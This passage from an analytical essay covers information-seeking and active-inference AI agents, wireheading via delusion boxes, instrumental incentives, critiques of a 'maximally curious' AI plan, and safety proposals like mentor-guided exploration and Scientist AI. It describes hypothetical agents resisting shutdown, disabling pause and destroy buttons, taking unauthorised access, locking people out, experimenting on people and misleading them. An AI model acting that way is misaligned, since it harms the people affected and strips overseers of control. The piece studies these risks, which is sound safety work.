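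An agent that seeks surprise can also choose badly if the world might end. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a failure in which only one action distinguishes between two hypotheses. Suppose that action has a 90% chance of ending everything before the agent sees the result. Another action has a 50% chance of ending everything and otherwise produces the same observation under both hypotheses. Counting only the observations the agent makes, the expected surprise is 0.300 nats for the first action and 0.347 for the second. The entropy-seeking agent therefore chooses the second action, even though it can't learn from it which hypothesis is true.

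Reward maximisers have to decide when to stop exploring and start using what they know. Orseau points out that a knowledge-seeking agent does not face this dilemma, because exploring is its whole task. So the agent also has no reason to stop when its exploration harms someone else.

### Whether it would fake its own observations

A reward maximiser that gains control of its reward signal may set the signal to its maximum and neglect its task, which researchers call wireheading. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau ask which kinds of agent would do something like this. They imagine a "delusion box" between the agent and the world, which the agent can program to turn any incoming observation into any other.

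| Agent | What it wants | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A high reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | To predict its next observation correctly | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | To rule out as many hypotheses as possible | Avoids using it constantly |

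A reward maximiser that normally averages half the maximum reward will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. The knowledge-seeking agent may try the box to find out how it works, but after that it has little more to learn from it. Orseau said in the interview with MIRI that knowledge "cannot be faked". The agent wrote the program that runs in the box, so it can predict the program's output, and an observation it can predict doesn't rule out any hypotheses. The world behind the box still contains things the agent doesn't know.

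Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Most of their arguments are informal, and the one about the box strictly applies only to an ideal agent that already knows its environment, though they expect an agent that is still learning to behave in much the same way. Their agent is also the entropy-seeking version, so real noise could hold its attention even though the box could not. Orseau acknowledged that one could call this self-delusion too.

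The argument also assumes that the agent remembers what it has learned. Suppose an agent is scored on the information it gains from each observation and can erase its own memory. It could find out whether the basement light is on, forget the answer and find out again, scoring 0.693 nats each time. Subtracting 0.693 nats whenever it forgets would remove the incentive, but only if the agent's score reflects the erasure. In the same interview, Orseau described work with Ring on environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and said the agent has difficulty noticing such changes.

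Curiosity is one protection against wireheading. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a reply to Ring and Orseau, argues that an agent can also avoid it by calculating utility from its model of the world instead of from its observations. Such an agent gains nothing by making an empty room look full, because its model still represents the room as empty. The model has to be accurate, but the reply points out that an agent with a bad model has worse problems than wireheading, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

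Agents that minimise expected free energy usually have preferences over observations, so they are more vulnerable to delusion boxes than a pure knowledge-seeker is. Suppose the parcel robot prefers seeing the parcel to seeing an empty room by 3 nats, as before, and thinks the two rooms are equally likely to hold it. Lower scores are better. Opening a door scores 1.549 on preference, minus 0.693 for the information gained, for a total of 0.856. Programming a delusion box to show a parcel scores 0.049. The robot would open a door instead only if the information term had a weight above about 2.2.

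### Better sensors, more computing power and wider access

An agent that wants information also has reason to want better sensors. Suppose somebody puts the parcel in one of the two rooms at random every morning, and the robot can't look into the rooms itself. A sign that is right 75% of the time gives it 0.131 nats a morning, and a perfect sign gives it 0.693. Over a hundred mornings the perfect sign gives it 56 nats more, so with a curiosity weight of 1 the robot would accept a lot that it dislikes to get a perfect sign.

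This incentive weakens when there is little left to find out. If the parcel never moves, neither sign can give the robot more than 0.693 nats in total. If the poorer sign's mistakes are independent, enough readings of it will provide nearly all of that information, and a better sign would only save time.

Computing power is a less obvious case. A faster processor brings no new observations, and the standard derivation of expected free energy assumes that the agent already draws the right conclusions from those it has. An agent that took this assumption literally would expect to learn nothing by thinking harder. It has a reason to want more computing power only if its world model includes its own limits. For example, if it has a recording that it can't decode but expects it could with more memory, then that memory is worth as much to it as a sensor that would reveal the same thing. Tarsney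 (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, likewise counts improvements to an agent's thinking as a way of acquiring information, because they help it get more out of evidence it already has.

Whether an agent seeks access depends on how far ahead it plans. The robot learns nothing from a key itself, so if it looks only one step ahead, it will never fetch one. Suppose it can plan further, and that fetching the caretaker's key leads to outcomes it likes less, by a total of 3 nats. If the key opens one office with eight equally likely contents, the robot expects to gain only 2.08 nats of information, so it leaves the key alone. If the key opens two such offices, the robot expects to gain 4.16 nats and takes it. The penalty for getting access often stays the same as the amount to be learned grows, so a curious agent can leave a small building alone but break into a large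 one.

Once the robot has looked into both offices, it has no reason to keep the key unless their contents change. An agent that sought empowerment would still keep the key.

### Staying in operation

Shutting down an information-seeking agent deprives it of whatever it would have gone on to learn. The parcel robot with flat preferences gains about half a nat each time it checks a room, so it loses about 50 nats if it is shut down a hundred checks early. An agent that expects to learn nothing more loses nothing, and one that plans only five steps ahead doesn't count any loss beyond the fifth step.

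Ring and Orseau compare the knowledge-seeking agent with the reward maximiser in a second version of their thought experiment, in which the environment can rewrite the agent's code. With a delusion box, the reward maximiser already gets the maximum reward at every step. Its only remaining risk is a change to its code that makes it stop using the box, so it acts as if survival were its only goal. The knowledge-seeking agent also has reason to protect its code, so that it can go on choosing informative actions, but it has to keep finding things out as well as survive.

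The difference matters when learning is dangerous. Suppose an agent can spend its last 30 days on routine work, learning 0.1 nats a day, or enter a damaged reactor and learn 5 nats before the heat destroys it. A knowledge-seeking agent would enter the reactor because it would learn only 3 nats from the routine work, while an agent that cared only about survival would stay outside.

Unlike a pure knowledge-seeker, an agent that minimizes expected free energy can have reason to prefer being shut down. With a curiosity weight of 1, and leaving out the extra term for learning parameters, the score for each step equals risk plus ambiguity, and neither can be negative. If shutdown simply ends the sum, every further step makes the total worse. For the robot with flat preferences over "parcel" and "empty room", each check scores about 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193, so a hundred checks score 19.3, compared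 with zero for immediate shutdown.

A designer could instead treat "off" as a lasting outcome that the robot likes as much as the other two. Each step spent off then scores 1.099 and each check about 0.598, so the robot resists shutdown. The robot is equally curious in both designs, which differ only in how they score being off. A designer might make that choice without thinking about shutdown.

### Experimenting on people

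People are hard to predict, and their ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal everything an agent might want to know about them. Suppose a clerk moves the parcels whenever the sign changes and the phone rings, which always happen together. The robot assigns equal probability to the clerk responding to the sign and to the phone, and it could watch for a year without learning which is right. If it changes the sign while the phone is silent, it can tell from the clerk's response, and it gains 0.693 nats of information at once.

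This experiment is harmless, but the calculation would be the same if the robot wanted to know whether the clerk would panic when locked in a cupboard. Information gain depends only on how much the robot's beliefs are likely to change. What happens to the clerk affects the score only through the preference distribution, which protects the clerk only if the designer thought of this harm, or of something general enough to cover it, and gave it enough weight.

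Asking people is often a good substitute for experimenting. If they answer such questions correctly nine times in ten, the robot can get 0.368 nats by asking, and the experiment offers only 0.325 more. A mild preference against experimenting would then be enough to prevent it. The robot would have more left to learn from the experiment if people couldn't predict their own reactions or had a reason to lie.

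The incentive also fades as the agent's model of people improves. Orseau and colleagues' agent can learn what an action would do without taking it, so it needn't lock anyone in a cupboard if it has already learned from milder experiments how people react to confinement. But people differ and change, so an agent that understood one clerk perfectly would still have something to learn from the next.

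### Making the world easier to predict, and the dark-room problem

Expected free energy penalizes plans that lead to ambiguous observations, so an agent has reason to repair a faulty sign or turn on a light. This is mostly the same as the incentive to get better sensors, because a clearer sign is also more informative. But an agent could also avoid ambiguity by going somewhere with nothing to observe.

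Critics of the free energy principle have long raised this as the dark-room problem. If living things act to minimise surprise, why don't they find a dark, silent room and stay there? The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the creature's model leads it to expect. An animal expects to be fed and warm, so starving in the dark would be very surprising. In expected free energy, the preference distribution gives the dark room a low probability. If that probability is 0.01, each step in the room scores 4.605, far worse than anything the warm-room agent faced.

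Active inference researchers can add that a dark room has no epistemic value, so a curious agent will leave it. This is true as long as there is something to learn outside. The warm-room agent went back to its room after reading the sign, and it would have gone back just as readily to a dark room if its designer had given darkness the highest probability. In the long run, an agent's preferences, rather than its curiosity, keep it out of the dark, so the reply is much more reassuring for animals, whose preferences evolution has shaped, than for a machine whose designer may have written them badly.

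A knowledge-seeking agent doesn't need such preferences. Orseau describes a trap in which every observation is the same whatever the agent does. The knowledge-seeking agent assigns the trap no value, but an agent designed to predict well might enter it because it would never make another mistake. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent blinds itself with the delusion box in a similar way.

The possibility that an agent will make other people more predictable is a more practical worry than dark rooms, and in this case curiosity and preference can favor opposite actions. Suppose the parcel robot has just found the parcel, and there is a one-in-five chance that someone will move it before the next check. The robot could lock the doors to prevent this.

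| | Cost on preference | Information gain (nats) | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the doors unlocked | 0.649 | 0.500 | 0.148 |
| Lock the doors | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |

The robot favors locking people out by a margin of only 0.1, compared with 0.6 for a robot without curiosity. If the curiosity weight were above 1.2, it would leave the doors open because it would value learning where the parcel had gone more than being certain of finding it. Its incentive to keep people from disturbing things comes from its preferences, and reducing its curiosity would make that incentive stronger.

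### What changes when information is a final goal

Safety researchers usually derive incentives like these by arguing that the behavior is useful for most possible goals. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized this argument for agents that move among a fixed set of states and collect a reward in each. Roughly, they proved that in environments with the right symmetries, the agent does best by keeping more states within reach under most ways of assigning the rewards. Suppose one door leads to permanent shutdown and another to three rooms where the agent could stay, and the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the four places. An agent that cares about the long run then avoids shutdown in three cases out of four.

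Tarsney gives a more general version that doesn't assume rewards of this kind. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one it wants. Power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one option allows every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

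This argument implies that most agents share the goals of surviving and gaining information. A destroyed agent can bring about only one distribution over outcomes, and it could usually have brought about the same one by surviving and doing nothing. Free information can't reduce the set of distributions an agent can bring about, since the agent can ignore it. The argument for acquiring resources is similar but needs more idealised assumptions, since few resources help with every goal.

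But real options usually open some possibilities and close others, so there may be no way to rank them by power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with the first option, which lets it avoid that outcome with probability 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome does better with the second, which lets it reach that outcome with probability 3/5 rather than 1/2. So you can't tell which option offers more useful power until you know something about what the agent wants. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the claim that agents seek power by default, but that the claim may be of little use for prediction unless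 an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which would suit almost any goal.

Other philosophers are more sceptical. As Tarsney describes their positions, Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are widely shared but doesn't count power among them, and David Thorstad argues that the theorems from reinforcement learning don't support fears of catastrophe.

We know what an information-seeking agent wants, so we don't need to treat its goal as random. Its incentives may look like those of other agents, but they stop applying at different points.

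| Behaviour | Ends, for an agent that wants information as a means, when | Ends, for an agent that wants information for itself, when |
|---|---|---|
| Getting sensors and access | No choice depends on what it would find | It would learn nothing new |
| Staying in operation | Its goal no longer needs it | It would learn nothing new |
| Experimenting on people | It can predict them well enough for its task | It can predict them as well as anyone could |
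| Making people predictable | Its goal is secure | It never had a reason to start |

An agent that wants information for its own sake will also give up other things to learn facts it can't use, such as whether the basement light is on. But it has little interest in power that gives it no information. It would trade the control room for the library with the scrolling pages, whereas most of Tarsney's random agents would want to keep at least some control over outcomes.

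Agents that minimise expected free energy (G) need not share a goal. One can collect keys while another sits in a warm room, just as two people can both maximise expected utility without wanting any of the same things. An agent that minimises G over its whole life can usually lower the total by planning further ahead and carrying out its plans more reliably. But this does not make minimising G the shared drive that safety researchers worry about, or active inference a formal theory of instrumental convergence. To derive a particular behaviour, you still need to know the agent's preferences, its world model and what it has left to learn.

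### Whether a curious AI would protect people

According to Fortune (2023), when Elon Musk presented his AI company xAI in July 2023, he said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He thought such an AI would favour humanity because a world with people is much more interesting than one without them, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with a moral code because someone would have to decide whose code to use, and because he feared that an AI trained to be good might become the opposite.

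Musk gave a newer version of the argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that people won't be able to control an AI vastly more intelligent than they are, so its values matter. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI with this mission should want both to spread. It should also want humanity to continue, because part of understanding the universe is finding out "where will humanity go?"

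Both versions depend on the claims that people are a rich source of information and that a curious agent will look after its sources. The first claim is plausible because people, unlike a locked office, keep doing new things, so the information they offer doesn't run out. Most critics dispute the second claim.

The blogger Scott Alexander stated their main objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies. An AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and use the other half for comparison. Even if it wanted to study happy people, it would eventually learn enough about them and turn to something else. Scientists who had built colonies of contented rats later returned to experiments in which rats drowned. Fortune made a similar point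 by citing a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer kills everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

Alexander also doubts that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it, since an AI might learn more by dissecting a few thousand people and then running simulations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argues, in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* from *If Anyone Builds It*, that happy, healthy, free people are not a particularly efficient means of producing truths. This objection is strong because it applies even if people are interesting. Musk compares people with rocks, but an agent that maximises information would compare keeping them with every other use of the same matter and energy.

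Zvi Mowshowitz applies this to the newer version in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk suggests that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all alike, but an AI that cared about variety could build robots that differed. And if the AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to reach is that humanity goes nowhere.

That last objection works better against some kinds of curiosity than others. An agent rewarded for being certain can earn its reward by destroying whatever it is uncertain about. Alexander imagines an AI that destroys the solar system so that it can know every fact about what remains. Expected information gain doesn't reward this, because the agent reduces its uncertainty by acting on the world rather than by observing it, and leaves itself less to learn. Alexander's suggestion that an AI might replace people with random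 noise applies to an agent that seeks surprise, but not to one that seeks information and can recognise noise. His example of the fruit flies is a problem for all three kinds of curiosity.

The best reply on Musk's side is that destroying people would be bad science. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity for decades, has argued along similar lines. An AI can learn things by watching a civilisation develop without interference that it couldn't learn from experiments on captives, because the experiments would change what they were meant to measure. To simulate people accurately, the AI would already need to know most of what it hoped to find out. And once people are gone, it can't make any observations of them that it didn't think to make earlier.

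The strength of this reply depends partly on the AI's patience. Suppose that taking a town apart would yield 1,000 nats of information at once, while leaving it alone would yield 2 nats a day. An agent that discounts the future by 0.1% a day values the second option at 2,000 nats and leaves the town alone, while one that discounts by 1% a day values it at 200 nats and takes the town apart. A patient AI with plenty of other matter to use might well preserve people for a very long time.

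But the reply only supports preserving people, not treating them well. The 2 nats a day might rise to 3 during a famine, which would give the AI a reason to cause one. It might also keep one town as an undisturbed sample and experiment on the rest. The AI would need some further value to prefer towns where people are happy, and that value would then produce most of the good behavior that Musk expects from curiosity.

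Another objection is that nobody knows how to train an AI to be curious in the intended way. Alexander points out that many goals would lead an AI to explore jungles and icy moons during training. One is curiosity only about things that already exist, which could lead a powerful AI to stop people having children. *If Anyone Builds It* cites xAI's chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company instructed it not to avoid well-supported politically incorrect claims. That episode shows how poorly an instruction can control a model, though it isn't evidence about what a truly curious AI would do. An agent that minimises expected free energy avoids part of this problem because its designer writes the drive into the formula, but it would still have a reason to take the town apart.

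Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, since people could order it to be curious and to stop if it started dissecting people. If the AI's final goal were curiosity, it would weigh an order to stop against the information it would lose by obeying.

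## Limiting the drive to explore without losing what it teaches

An order to stop doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible. Most theories of exploration avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any situation it has left, so a mistake only wastes time. That assumption fails if the parcel robot rolls into a lift shaft to explore it, because the robot can't get back out to use what it learns.

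### Why persistent exploration ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, examined what happens without this assumption. They studied agents that are "asymptotically optimal". In any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. (This is a lenient standard. A robot at the bottom of the shaft meets it, because nothing it could do from there would be any better.)

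Their theorem also assumes "No Heaven", which means that nothing the agent can do in its real environment leads to nearly maximal rewards forever. An asymptotically optimal agent will then, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting chances to roll into a lift shaft but does so only a limited number of times.
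2. A computer could simulate an environment that matches the real one so far, but in which rolling into a shaft once more brings maximal rewards forever.
3. In that environment, the agent would keep passing up something much better than what it has, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there.
4. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every such environment must therefore keep trying everything, in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps coming up.
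5. If one of the things it tries has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero. With ε at 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tries.

The agent avoids destroying itself only if it stops having opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an agent that loses every such opportunity usually loses many ordinary abilities too. They point out that even a pen gives a person the means to destroy themselves.

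Exploring by information gain does not protect an agent. Two of the agents the theorem covers, BayesExp and Inq, explore this way, as does Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent.

An agent that minimises expected free energy is covered only if it explores just as persistently, and it usually doesn't. Its curiosity about lasting facts fades, and with a fixed curiosity weight it can permanently give up on the best action. Cohen and colleagues give an example of a reward maximiser that stops exploring. One lever always pays 0.5. Another pays nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never pay. The second lever is worth trying at first, but if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the lever will never pay and doesn't try it again.

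A curiosity bonus would delay this but not prevent it. However long the agent waits after that failure, it can learn at most 0.055 nats from another try, which would lower its expected reward by at least about 0.45. It would therefore try again only if its curiosity weight, β, were above about 8. A designer who keeps raising β as the remaining information shrinks, as Li and colleagues' minimum weight can require, brings the agent closer to the persistence the theorem describes.

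Even an agent the theorem doesn't apply to can be destroyed by trying something once. The parcel robot is most likely to roll into the shaft on its first morning, when it has the most to learn.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, either a person or another agent that people already trust. Mentee usually takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it is more likely to let the mentor choose when it expects to learn a lot from watching.

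To set this probability, Mentee considers spells of mentoring of every length m and calculates how much each would teach it, V, about both the environment and the mentor's habits. The probability is a sum of terms of the form

weight · min(1, ηV/m)

where the weights add up to 1 and η sets how readily Mentee defers. The weight for a single step is ½, so with η at 0.1, a step that offers 2 bits of information adds 0.1 to the probability. The sum also includes spells that could have begun a few steps earlier, which keeps the probability up long enough for the mentor to finish a lesson.

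Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment and the mentor's policy are among the possibilities Mentee considers. They prove that Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor then falls to zero, because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty and mentoring uses this up. They also prove that in the long run Mentee expects at least as much reward as it would get by following the mentor.

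The experiment placed Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap. Falling into a trap gave a reward of −30 on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. This is encouraging, but the grid was small and real mentors rarely know where every trap is.

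Mentee uses information gain to decide whether it or its mentor acts. Its own goal is only reward, so it has no reason to give up reward to learn whether the basement light is on. But its deferral rule counts useless information too, so it can waste the mentor's time on the light.

The designer gives up any discovery that requires exploring where the mentor wouldn't go. Mentee can still walk into a trap while acting alone if it wrongly believes something good is there. Cohen and colleagues say explicitly that they guarantee safe exploration, not a safe agent.

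Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, criticise guarantees that judge an agent only from the state it has reached. They imagine two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever ("Heaven") and the other to low rewards forever ("Hell"). An agent that picks Hell still meets such a guarantee, because every later action is equally bad. Their agent asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations, and they compare its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. They prove that the average shortfall and the rate of asking both fall to zero.

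The shortfall may shrink very slowly, though. Their upper limit on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions along which situations can differ. Cutting the corresponding limit on the average shortfall tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many steps if n is 1, and 10²² times as many if n is 10.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, build an agent that is averse to novelty. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its world model allows for a huge loss. If that loss were 100, an agent used to earning 0.9 would refuse an unfamiliar plan with a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of the loss, because the plan's expected value is −0.01. Mentors take over whenever the agent's prospects look poor, and at random times so that it can keep learning.

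Ebtekar and Cohen prove that their agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that if a new kind of event has a simple enough description, a mentor will trigger it before the agent does on its own. But with the schedule in their theorem and a discount factor of 0.99, mentors would still be choosing about 70% of the agent's actions after a million steps. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, studies an agent that has no mentor and can decline to act when a situation looks unfamiliar.

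### Turning curiosity down, narrowing it or replacing it

A designer without a mentor can lower the curiosity weight β over time. This changes the agent's values and limits how much preference the agent can give up out of curiosity. If people keep moving the parcel, each check offers the robot about half a nat of information. With β fixed at 1, the robot may keep giving up half a unit of preference per check for as long as it runs. If β starts at 1 and falls by 1% a step, the total it gives up can't exceed 50 units.

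A less curious agent may stop noticing changes in its surroundings, and once β falls below Li and colleagues' minimum, their guarantee that the agent will reach the truth no longer holds. An open-loop agent also loses a capability, because curiosity was its only reason to read useful signs. The parcel robot's incentive to lock people out gets stronger as the robot becomes less curious.

Both this schedule and Byrnes's suggestion to switch off an innate curiosity drive later in training make curiosity strongest when the agent knows least about what is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that exploring might lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck, until the child can judge which unknowns are too dangerous to investigate. The parcel robot could likewise spend its most curious weeks in a building with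 locked lift shafts, as long as it learns about shafts before it leaves.

Another option is to count only information about variables the designer has chosen. With any β above 0.289, an open-loop agent in the two-door example would then read the perfect sign about the prize and ignore the one about the basement light. Adjusting β alone could not achieve this. The change again affects the agent's values, and it leaves the agent less prepared for new goals because it may never have learned the facts they depend on.

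It also leaves the agent free to investigate anything that bears on the chosen variable. If the basement light correctly indicates nine times in ten which door hides the prize, looking at it is worth 0.368 nats after all. Similarly, an agent that counts only information about a parcel could be driven to read the clerk's diary, because the diary might mention the parcel.

The third option is to remove the bonus and have the agent plan closed-loop, so that it seeks information only when it expects to use it. This makes the agent more capable and removes one of its values. But it requires much more computation, and real planners can look only so far ahead. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without two corrections, one that makes inference choose a good policy and one that adds information seeking. In three small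 grid worlds, agents with both corrections did better than agents missing one or both. A designer who replaces the bonus with better planning should therefore expect to lose some performance, at least until the planner can look far enough ahead.

A closed-loop planner still has reason to acquire keys and better sensors while its task requires them, and it will be better at getting them.

### Uncertainty about what people want

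A designer can give an agent a reason to ask questions by leaving it unsure what people want. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences but has to learn them from that person.

Suppose the robot is deciding whether to tidy the clerk's desk. The clerk will value this at either 1 or −2, and answering a question is worth −0.1 to the clerk. If the robot thinks the clerk will like it with probability p, then tidying without asking is worth 3p − 2, asking first is worth p − 0.1, and doing nothing is worth 0. The robot therefore asks whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.95, even without a curiosity bonus.

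The robot also has a reason to obey an order to stop, because the order is evidence about what the clerk wants. If the robot was 97% sure that the clerk would like a tidy desk and the order lowers its confidence to 30%, the value of tidying falls from 0.91 to −1.1.

This protection depends on the robot being uncertain. At 97% confidence, it would have tidied without asking, even if it was wrong about the clerk. Heitzig and Potham (2026) raise the more basic objection in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that assistance games assume a person has one true set of preferences that the agent can identify, whereas people's goals change and their behaviour may not reveal them.

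Adding a curiosity bonus wouldn't fix the robot's overconfidence. The clerk's reaction to a tidied desk would be as informative as an answer, so the bonus would favour tidying as much as asking. If the robot were 95% sure that the clerk would object, the bonus would change the robot's behaviour, but only by making it needlessly ask the clerk about tidying that it was already unlikely to do.

Uncertainty about preferences affects the agent's values. It slows the agent down, takes up some of people's time, and leaves the designer unable to read the agent's exact goal in advance.

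### Separating the learner from the actor

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system called Scientist AI that learns about the world but leaves action to people. They argue that an AI system is dangerous in the way agents are only if it has intelligence, ways of affecting the world, and goals. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities, so the proposal restricts both capability and value.

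One part of the system proposes theories that would explain the data, and another answers questions by averaging over those theories. The system keeps no memory between questions. According to LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio works, the design is based on the principle that understanding, however deep, can be separated from preferences about how the world unfolds.

The system still needs new data, and it uses information gain to get it:

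1. It assigns a probability to each theory that could explain the existing data.
2. A generator proposes experiments, favouring those likely to reveal the most about which theory is right.
3. The system estimates how likely each experiment is to cause harm, and a guardrail rejects the dangerous ones.
4. People carry out or simulate the rest and add the results to the data.

The quantity in the second step is epistemic value, but here it only ranks suggestions. It still doesn't measure harm, so the guardrail has to block harmful experiments, such as locking the clerk in a cupboard.

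Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge several ways unwanted agency could return in their Scientist AI. A system designed to make accurate predictions over the long run might try to make the world more predictable, so they train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data. A system that designs experiments might tamper with its sources of information, so they would have it reason about an imaginary world that its own computations can't affect. A user could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and then doing it.

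In their 2026 paper on the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues put an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous system by accident. This limit is the largest share of dangerous systems among those with the same training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could raise that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors, which few systems would make by chance. The factor should also be small because nothing in the training rewards a system for the effects of its answers. The proof doesn't cover misuse or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor.

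A designer mainly gives up speed. People can run laboratory experiments for the system, but the parcel robot would be of little use if someone had to approve and carry out each check of a room.

### Giving the control to people

An agent could also try to increase people's empowerment instead of its own. Having more options helps people with almost any long-term goal, so the agent could help without knowing what their goals are. But empowerment measures the options people have, not whether they use them. Someone with enough savings to buy any one of eight things has 3 bits of choice, and spending the savings leaves none. An agent that maximised that person's empowerment might therefore prefer that they never spent anything.

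Heitzig and Potham avoid part of this problem by measuring a person's power as

log₂ Σ C²

where C is the probability that the person would achieve a given goal if they pursued it, discounted for delay, and the sum is over all the goals they might have. If each of four buttons reliably brings up its own picture, the person in front of them has 2 bits of power over which picture appears. If each button works only 70% of the time, they have 0.97 bits. An option that the agent would never let the person use adds nothing, so the agent has to let people spend their savings eventually.

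The agent may ask a person to confirm an instruction before obeying it. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, where the person makes mistakes 10% of the time and the value of a goal falls by 1% with each step of delay, the agent asks for one confirmation and then obeys.

Their analysis also predicts less welcome behaviour. In a simple model with a pause button and a destroy button, the agent usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help. If its help is valuable enough, it disables the pause button too. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the agent might mislead people about each other when false beliefs would help them coordinate, or become more powerful than people by making discoveries that only it can understand. This objective therefore gives the agent a reason to preserve itself even though it has no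 desire for information or for power of its own.

An assistant's effect on people also depends on whose power it counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) reports that an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 106 of 110 simulated layouts. When the assistant instead maximised the sum of the two, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts, with no significant effect in the rest. Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to the people with the least power. At one setting of their formula, no gain for one person can make up for reducing another's power from 1 bit to zero.

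Making an agent seek to empower people changes its values. The designer gives up an assistant that simply does what people want now for one that also judges whether doing so would leave them with too little power.

### Whether active inference is inherently safer

Some researchers think active inference agents need fewer of these restrictions. *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference* (Wen, 2025) proposes teams of agents that use language models to write their world models and preferences in plain English. The agents form a hierarchy with human values at the top, and higher agents pass preferences down to lower ones. Wen argues that people could read such a system's beliefs and preferences, and that its drive to minimise surprise would make it cautious and open to correction. Wen contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where agents may exploit errors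 in their reward functions or explore unsafely.

The argument from surprise is weak because the information term in expected free energy can draw an agent towards unfamiliar places. Ebtekar and Cohen had to add an aversion to novelty. Even a real drive to avoid surprise wouldn't make an agent open to correction, because people can surprise it with their orders. The parcel robot had a reason to lock the doors because people kept moving the parcel. Expected free energy also doesn't keep the robot away from the delusion box or guarantee that it will accept being switched off.

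Wen's case for readable beliefs and preferences is stronger, since a preference written in English is easier to correct than one spread through a neural network. But the desire for information is in the formula that ranks plans, so it won't appear in a list of preferences. Wen's agents do write out how much information they expect from each plan, which would help if their written reasoning matched what determined their choices. This benefit doesn't depend on free energy, because a reward maximiser could also write down its world model, goals and reasons.

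Wen expects such agents to develop strategies for acquiring resources and preserving themselves, and recommends watching for survival strategies in agents that are due for replacement. As a safeguard, Wen proposes requiring agents to express every instrumental goal as an extension of their written preferences. Getting into the locked office to satisfy curiosity isn't an extension of any preference, so an agent would have to leave the goal out or invent a reason for it. Wen acknowledges that these predictions are hypothetical and need experimental testing.

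In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe a "gatekeeper" outside the agent that uses free energy to score the agent's plans against preferences the agent can't see. The gatekeeper takes over when the risk is too high. The paper suggests the free energy of the future, which penalizes information gain, for safety-critical uses, and recommends expected free energy for fields such as research, where exploring is welcome.

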